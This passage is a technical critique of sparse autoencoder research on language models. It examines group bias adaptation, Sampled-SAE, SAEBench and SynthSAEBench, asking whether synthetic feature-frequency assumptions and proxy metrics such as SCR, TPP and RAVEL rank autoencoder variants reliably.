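By Chen and colleagues' formula, the band is narrow only when d, the number of dimensions, is smaller than the square root of the number of features. They expect a narrow band in language models because these have many more features than dimensions, but the formula requires more than that. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models they studied, has 1,536 dimensions, so it would need more than about 2.4 million features. Nobody knows how many it has, but with fewer features the band would be wide and a handful of groups could cover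 most frequencies.

Chen and colleagues also prove that training with a single target recovers every feature. The simplest form of the theorem assumes that all features are equally common, which is the one case where several targets are unnecessary. They say their full analysis covers more general data and extends to several groups. The proof also requires a number of latents that grows exponentially with the number of active features. With three active features and a target of 10%, this means roughly 1,000 latents per feature, but their experiments on the resonance band used only about four.

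#### A test in which only L0 varies

The 2026 version adds a comparison with TopK. The data have 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half the samples contain 3 active features and the other half contain 20, so L0 varies widely, but every feature still fires with the same probability:

f = (3 + 20) / (2 × 128) ≈ 0.09

Each autoencoder had 8,192 latents. GBA used ten groups, with targets either from 0.1% to 50% ("full coverage") or from 0.1% to 1% ("misspecified").

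| Method | Features recovered out of 128, cosine above 0.8 | Features recovered out of 128, cosine above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| GBA, full coverage | 128 | 128 |
| GBA, misspecified | 49 | 5 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 128 | 126 |
| TopK, k = 30 | 126 | 31 |
| TopK, k = 50 | 121 | 30 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GBA adapts to varying sparsity without much tuning, while TopK depends on a good choice of k. The average number of active features is 11.5, so every k they tried (20, 30 and 50) was too high, although they call these values reasonable guesses for that average. They did not include BatchTopK, which lets L0 vary between samples and is the more obvious competitor. Most of TopK's decline appears only at the stricter threshold, and with k = 50 it still had a latent within 37 degrees of almost every feature.

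The misspecified run is the clearest published example of a wrong frequency assumption. Its highest target frequency was 1%, but each feature fired on 9% of samples. An accurate latent would have fired far more often than its target, and GBA would have kept lowering that latent's bias. At the stricter threshold, the autoencoder recovered 5 of the 128 features, while TopK recovered 30 even with the worst k.

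In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that this experiment is not evidence about the recovery of rare features in language. The samples vary in how many features they contain, but all the features appear equally often, so none are rare. Seven of the ten groups in the full-coverage run had ceilings below 9% and so had no feature of the right frequency to learn. Those groups did no harm here because each of the others had about 819 latents for 128 features, but in an autoencoder with fewer latents than features, they would waste latents needed to learn features.

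#### Unequal frequencies

Chen and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that does vary frequency. They split 384 features into a common half and a rare half, kept the average frequency fixed, and compared GBA with four groups against a version with a single target. The four-group version recovered clearly more features when the rare half fired less than 0.3 times as often as the common half.

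With three active features per sample, that ratio corresponds to frequencies of about 1.2% and 0.36%. The result supports using several targets, since a single target already did worse with such a small difference in frequency. But two frequencies are very different from a continuous tail over several orders of magnitude. The experiment also left out TopK and the other standard variants, so it can't show whether GBA handles rare features better than they do.

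#### Results on language models

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders with 66,000 latents on 100 million tokens. At the same L0, GBA reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK and better than L1 or the single-target version. The lowest target made little difference as long as the highest was large enough, but a highest target of 5% increased the reconstruction error. This effect resembles the one in the misspecified run but is much milder. It suggests that the activations contain directions that an autoencoder needs to use on more than 5% of tokens.

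Chen and colleagues also report that GBA learns more consistent latents than TopK. With GBA, 0.37% of latents (about 240 of 66,000) had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to some latent from another random seed, compared with 0.32% (about 210) with TopK. L1 was more consistent than either by most of their measures.

Compared with six published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, GBA had the highest explained variance (0.90), the least absorption and the most live latents (97%). We would hope for these results from a method that prevents latents from dying, but the other autoencoders came from a separate project, so differences in training could account for part of the gap.

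### Selecting latents by their activity in a batch

Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, worry that BatchTopK creates an "activation lottery", in which rare latents with very large values crowd out latents that fire weakly but consistently. Their method, Sampled-SAE, scores every latent based on its values across the batch and keeps the K × ℓ highest-scoring latents as candidates. BatchTopK then selects an average of K active latents per token from these candidates. When ℓ is large enough, the method is equivalent to ordinary BatchTopK.

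A small ℓ forces latents to be dense. If K latents are active on the average token and only K × ℓ are available, the average candidate must fire on 1/ℓ of the tokens in the batch, which is 20% when ℓ = 5. Oozeer and colleagues found up to three times as many latents firing on more than 10% of tokens as in BatchTopK, and took this as a sign that BatchTopK underuses dense latents. But the method would produce many dense latents even if the activations had no dense features, as long as the same latents were candidates in most batches.

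#### What the scores favour

One score is the length (L2 norm) of a latent's vector of values across the batch, and another is the square of that length. Squaring doesn't change the order, so both scores must choose the same candidates, although Oozeer and colleagues describe them as different criteria. In the appendix, the probing results for the L2 norm and for "leverage", apparently another name for the squared norm, match to the last digit.

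Neither score favours consistent latents over rare, strong ones. Oozeer and colleagues compare a latent that fires at 10 on half of the samples with one that fires at 100 on 5% of them. The second has the higher L2 norm, because its squared values average 500 and the first's average 50, but the paper states that the first does. The score is proportional to frequency times squared strength, which already determines how much a latent reduces the reconstruction error.

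#### The synthetic test groups

To test the lottery directly, Oozeer and colleagues planted 1,024 features in 256 dimensions and divided them by frequency and strength. The main text lists settings for only three of the four groups, and two of those are identical. The strengths come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, for which the average size is 0.8σ, so we can work out σ from the averages in the appendix:

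| Group | Features | Average size when active | Implied σ | Stated frequency × σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and strong | 265 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Common and strong | 237 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Rare and weak | 288 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.0008 |
| Common and weak | 234 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.008 |

The main text gives σ = 0.2 for the common and strong group, which must be a mistake. The last column uses the stated frequencies of 2% and 20%, assuming that the missing group also fires on 2% of samples. These frequencies can't be right either, because they would give an average L0 of about 105, but the appendix reports 61.5. If the rare features do fire on 2% of samples, the common ones must fire on about 11%.

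With either set of frequencies, the method's main scores would rank the common, weak features in the test data below the rare, strong ones. The common, weak features are the kind that the method should protect.

BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance in these data, which is nearly all the variance that didn't come from the added noise. The Sampled-SAEs did substantially worse, and Oozeer and colleagues were still trying to fix unstable training when they published. They planned to measure recovery in each of the four groups but report no results for this. An autoencoder can reconstruct data well without learning the true features, especially with only 10,000 training samples, so BatchTopK's 99% doesn't show that it avoided the lottery.

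#### Results on Pythia-160M

The remaining evidence comes from one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, where the true frequencies are unknown. With the L2 score and ℓ = 5, the autoencoder left 4.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.5% for BatchTopK. Absorption was lower. Classifiers that used only a few latents were sometimes more accurate:

| Latents in the classifier | Accuracy, Sampled-SAE | Accuracy, BatchTopK |
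|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 68% |
| 2 | 76% | 76% |
| 5 | 85% | 80% |
| 10 | 86% | 88% |

Oozeer and colleagues found no evidence that denser latents are easier to interpret. Agreement between random seeds also fell, with an average cosine similarity between a latent and its closest match from another seed of about 0.18 for the L2 score, compared with 0.28 for BatchTopK. Peng and colleagues found that common latents are usually more stable, so a method that steered training towards common features should have raised this similarity. Dense latents may be an exception, because they can rotate within a shared subspace from one seed to the next.

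## Do rankings from synthetic data hold on language models?

Synthetic data can help researchers choose an autoencoder variant only if the variants that do well on it also do well on language models. Nobody can measure recovery on a language model, so researchers compare variants on proxy tasks, such as identifying French text with a single latent. Matryoshka does well on both SynthSAEBench and these tasks, but some of the tasks are unreliable, and the agreement is weak evidence about firing frequencies.

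### Rankings in SAEBench

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M and scored them on eight metrics. They compared seven variants, including L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0s from 20 to 1,000. The table shows how Matryoshka ranked among the largest autoencoders for Gemma, at L0s of roughly 40 to 200.

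| Metric | What it tests | Matryoshka's place |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the language model still predicts text well when it uses the reconstruction | Slightly behind |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a written description of a latent predicts where it fires | Not best |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact | Not best |
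| Sparse probing | Whether a classifier can detect a concept from one or a few latents | Best or near best |
| Absorption | Whether a general latent misses cases that a specific latent has taken over | Best |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan without changing its language | Best |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing latents for gender corrects a biased classifier of professions | Best |
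| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing latents for one class harms only that class's classifier | Best |

Matryoshka's lead depends on width, and Karvonen and colleagues write that it may shrink or disappear in smaller autoencoders. As the other variants got wider, their absorption and SCR scores got worse, while Matryoshka's generally held steady or improved. RAVEL scores tend to rise with L0 for all variants, so comparing variants at different L0s could rank the wrong one first.

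TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU were often hard to tell apart. Korznikov and colleagues found the same for BatchTopK and JumpReLU when they trained both at an L0 of 160 with three random seeds each:

| Activations | Explained variance, BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Sparse probing with one latent, BatchTopK and JumpReLU | RAVEL, BatchTopK and JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.852 and 0.852 | 0.721 and 0.704 | 0.720 and 0.722 |
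| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | 0.887 and 0.887 | 0.806 and 0.813 | 0.512 and 0.511 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | 0.805 and 0.805 | 0.766 and 0.798 | 0.533 and 0.527 |

The probing scores varied between seeds by a standard deviation of about 0.03, so none of these differences is meaningful.

A change in training reversed the ranking of L1 autoencoders on absorption, even though the language models were the same. In the first release of SAEBench, L1 autoencoders had low absorption. After Karvonen and colleagues adopted a newer training recipe, L1 autoencoders had the highest absorption of any variant. The researchers believe the original L1 autoencoders had scored well because many of their latents were dead.

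### The case for transfer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on SynthSAEBench transfer to language models because the benchmark reproduces five known patterns:

- Matryoshka has good latents despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit has good reconstruction but poor latents.
- Latents detect features less accurately than supervised classifiers do.
- Raising L0 improves recall but lowers precision.
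- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.

The evidence for the third pattern comes from linear classifiers, or probes, trained for the most common features on two million labelled activations, with a separate threshold for each feature. The probes averaged a precision of 0.980, a recall of 0.968 and an F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder's latents had an F1 of about 0.88. The planted features are linear directions by construction, so this gap can't come from the features having a more complicated form.

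The comparison with language models is less direct than it seems. On language models, researchers usually train a classifier on several latents and compare it with one trained on the activations. The F1 of 0.88 on SynthSAEBench instead measures how well single latents detect features without any further training. Chanin later ran a test closer to the language model one, training classifiers on 16 latents at a time. Nearly all the autoencoders then detected individual common features with over 99% accuracy, so a classifier trained on the activations could beat them by at most one percentage point.

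The high accuracy also depends on half of the test samples containing the feature. Suppose a feature is present in 0.5% of samples, and a detector finds 99% of its appearances but also fires on 1% of the other samples. The detector's accuracy on a balanced test is 99%. On samples where the feature has its usual frequency, two thirds of the detector's firings are false alarms, and its F1 is only about 0.5. Balanced tests therefore understate the problem of false alarms, which is one of the main difficulties of detecting rare features.

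#### Whether the patterns depend on frequency

The five patterns support the benchmark's frequency distribution only if they would be less likely under a different one. The available evidence suggests that at least some of them would not be. Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit largely kept their leads when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, hierarchy depth, feature strengths and overall firing rate. They present this stability as a strength, but it also means that we can't use the patterns to determine which of these settings resembles a language model. They did not vary the shape of the frequency distribution, so its effect is unknown.

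We would expect the fourth pattern under almost any frequency distribution, because an autoencoder that activates more latents usually detects more true appearances of features and produces more false positives.

The first pattern matches less well when we compare autoencoders of the same width. Matryoshka led clearly on SynthSAEBench with 4,096 latents, but on SAEBench its lead was clearest with about 65,000 latents and could disappear in smaller autoencoders. The ratio of latents to features may matter more than width, but nobody knows that ratio for Gemma.

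Two of the patterns also depend on how researchers train the autoencoders. In Korznikov and colleagues' runs on SynthSAEBench data, Matryoshka came last, and BatchTopK matched JumpReLU only at the higher k. If a pattern can disappear while the data stay the same, seeing it in another study isn't strong evidence that the data are realistic.

Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, call TopK's lead in their own synthetic results an artefact of their simplified data, because TopK autoencoders with partly random weights scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on Gemma. But TopK also led in their runs on SynthSAEBench data, which have correlations and a hierarchy. And if scores on Gemma aren't a reliable measure of whether an autoencoder has recovered the true features, they can't show that TopK failed to do so.

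### Testing the proxy metrics

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used synthetic data to test SAEBench's metrics. He trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, five variants at each of seven L0s from 15 to 45, and calculated their true MCC and F1. He then built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. For example, a probing task might involve predicting whether planted feature 1,347 is active. He could not test RAVEL and automated interpretability this way because they need real language.

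He also included three deliberately damaged autoencoders and a perfect one, called the oracle, whose latents exactly matched the 4,096 most common features. A good metric should rank the oracle first.

The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and true quality for the 35 trained autoencoders. A value of 1 means the metric and true quality rank the autoencoders in the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. Every row uses features drawn from the 4,096 most common, except the second probing task, which also uses rarer ones.

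| Metric | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, mixed combinations | 16 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing followed MCC fairly well, though its accuracy on single features was so high that it could hardly separate good autoencoders from one another. TPP scores at the standard setting of 10 latents were unrelated to MCC. SCR looked reasonable at 10 latents, but it ranked 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders above the oracle. With 500 latents, better autoencoders tended to get worse scores.

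Firing rates affected how well the metrics worked. Chanin repeated the test on three versions of the benchmark: one with every firing probability halved, one with every probability multiplied by 1.5, and one with more variable strengths. Among trained autoencoders, SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.30 at the lower firing rate, −0.10 at the higher rate, and 0.90 with more variable strengths. Each version had only five trained autoencoders, so the individual values are uncertain. Two unrelated rankings of five items would correlate at 0.90 or more about 4% of the time.

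Chanin saw a clearer change when he used probing to detect features outside the 4,096 most common. The autoencoders were not expected to learn these features, so probing scores on them should not correlate with MCC. The correlation was 0.13 with halved probabilities but 0.73 with the higher ones, this time including the damaged autoencoders and the oracle. He suggests that when these rarer features fire more often, a probe can detect them indirectly through latents for correlated features. A proxy metric that works at one set of frequencies may therefore need to be checked again at another.

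#### Consequences for Matryoshka's lead

Two of Matryoshka's five leads in SAEBench were on SCR and TPP, which Chanin recommends avoiding. His synthetic test alone isn't enough to reject these metrics, because it is valid only if SynthSAEBench is realistic enough to judge metrics meant for language models. But he also found problems with both on Gemma 2 2B. He trained four BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on that model, and the TPP scores of all four fell during training when measured by removing 50 or more latents. SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders even when measured by removing only 10.

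Karvonen and colleagues mainly report SCR and TPP with 20 latents removed. At that setting, BatchTopK's SCR fell by about 0.07 per billion training tokens, while the SCR of the Matryoshka autoencoder with a k of 50 rose slightly. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR could therefore grow during training just because BatchTopK's score falls.

The remaining three leads are on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Chanin's tests on Gemma support one of RAVEL's component scores, which barely changed when he repeated the evaluation. Default sparse probing with one latent was noisier. He estimates that two autoencoders evaluated once each must differ by at least 0.035 before the difference is reliable. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of five cut this threshold to 0.004. Similar Matryoshka autoencoders were hard to separate even with that version, so SAEBench is better suited to comparing very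 different variants than to choosing between small changes.

### Frozen baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested the language model metrics by restricting what an autoencoder could learn. They made three kinds of baseline:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' decoder directions stay at random starting values, and training changes only the rest.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, while the decoder and the activation thresholds can change.
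- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

If high scores require learning the model's features, they argue, the baselines should do much worse than fully trained autoencoders. Their headline results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B are close: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. The detailed results at an L0 of 160 are more mixed:

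| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Gemma, sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Gemma, RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, explained variance | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B, sparse probing | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, RAVEL | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

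The headline probing score came from the frozen decoder and the headline RAVEL score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matched full training on every metric. Across both language models, fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With three seeds per setting, the tests could easily have missed some smaller differences.

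#### How random the baselines are

Freezing the decoder is a weak test of interpretability and sparse probing, because neither metric uses the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope autoencoder, its interpretability score stayed at 0.79 and its probing accuracy at 0.86, while its RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The frozen encoder is a more relevant baseline for these two metrics, and it did worse. On Gemma, its probing score was 0.08 below full training, and only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7.

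The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. Suppose r is a latent's random starting direction and f is a true feature perpendicular to it. Training could move the latent to

w = 0.8r + 0.6f

This direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, so the rule allows it, and a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, even the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of being able to point exactly along a given feature, but it can still learn a large component of one.

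On Llama, RAVEL scores fall in a narrow range. One failed JumpReLU baseline scored 0.485, even though it explained none of the variance and its latents did no better than guessing on sparse probing. The fully trained JumpReLU scored only 0.527. A baseline that scores 0.49 is therefore close to useless, despite reaching more than 90% of the fully trained score.

Despite these problems, the baselines show that a high score on a language model is poor evidence of feature recovery. A soft-frozen autoencoder on Gemma kept its RAVEL score even though its directions had to stay mostly random. If a synthetic benchmark and SAEBench rank two variants in the same order, both rankings might be right, or both might depend on something other than feature recovery. If they disagree, we can't assume that the synthetic benchmark is wrong.

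### What SynthSAEBench matches

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the length of SynthSAEBench activations to that of activations at layer 10 of Pythia-160M, with an average of 28 and a standard deviation of 5. They say they do not know how to set other parameters, including the hierarchy and the amount of superposition.

The average length reveals little about frequency. When directions barely overlap, the squared length is roughly the number of active features times their average squared strength:

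√(34 × 4.8²) ≈ 28

Here 34 is the benchmark's average L0 and 4.8 is the approximate strength of a typical active feature. An L0 of 136 with half the strength would give the same length, and so would an L0 of 34 with equally common features. Matching the average length therefore determines neither L0 nor how unequal the frequencies are.

The standard deviation is a little more informative. A rough calculation from the hierarchy suggests that L0 has a standard deviation of about 11 around its mean of 34, which would give length a standard deviation of about 4.5. Independent features would give only about 2.4. Pythia matches the higher figure, which is some support for features that fire in groups, but feature strengths that vary together from token to token could produce the same spread.

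Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also estimate that features in SynthSAEBench overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The billion is a guess, and the comparison concerns only the features' directions. If a billion features had the benchmark's average L0 of 34, the average feature would fire about once in 29 million samples, compared with about once in 480 in SynthSAEBench. With 16,384 features in a smaller space, the benchmark can match the overlap among a billion features, but it can't also match how rarely they would fire.

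### Comparing the densities directly

A fairer check would compare density histograms from SynthSAEBench and a language model for the same variant, width and L0. Neither Chanin and Garriga-Alonso nor Korznikov and colleagues report this comparison. It should take little compute, because training on SynthSAEBench takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. SAEBench already includes BatchTopK autoencoders with about 4,000 latents for layer 8 of Pythia-160M, and its software records how often each latent fires. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, the same as SynthSAEBench's.

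To estimate what a mismatch at the dense end might look like, we assume that both autoencoders have 4,096 latents and an L0 of 25. For the synthetic column, we also assume perfect latents for the most common features. For the other column, we use the curve that Ayonrinde fitted to language model latents.

| | SynthSAEBench | Language model, from Ayonrinde's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the most common latent | 40% | 51% |
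| Latents above 10% | About 15 | About 32 |
| Their contribution to L0 | 2.5 | 6.6 |

These are predictions, and Ayonrinde's curve may not fit Pythia at this width. Training an autoencoder would also shift the synthetic densities through absorption and hedging.

For this comparison, researchers using BatchTopK should match the L0 measured after training instead of k. They should train both autoencoders on the same number of samples and evaluate them on enough documents to measure rare latents. Histograms from several seeds and neighbouring layers of Pythia would show how much variation to expect within one language model. Researchers should also count the dense latents that form opposite pairs, since SynthSAEBench has no two-signed dense directions and its total number of dense latents could match Pythia's by accident.

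An autoencoder with 4,096 latents would reveal little about the rarest features. Repeating the test with 32,768 latents would help, because the autoencoder would have more latents than SynthSAEBench has features. The extra latents could only die, or split or mix features already learned, whereas on Pythia they might still learn rarer ones.

If the histograms differed, researchers could adjust the synthetic frequencies until the histograms matched and rank the variants again with the same training recipe. If Matryoshka ranked first under both sets of frequencies, the original mismatch would matter little for choosing a variant. If another variant ranked first after the adjustment, that would be direct evidence that the frequency distribution had affected the ranking.
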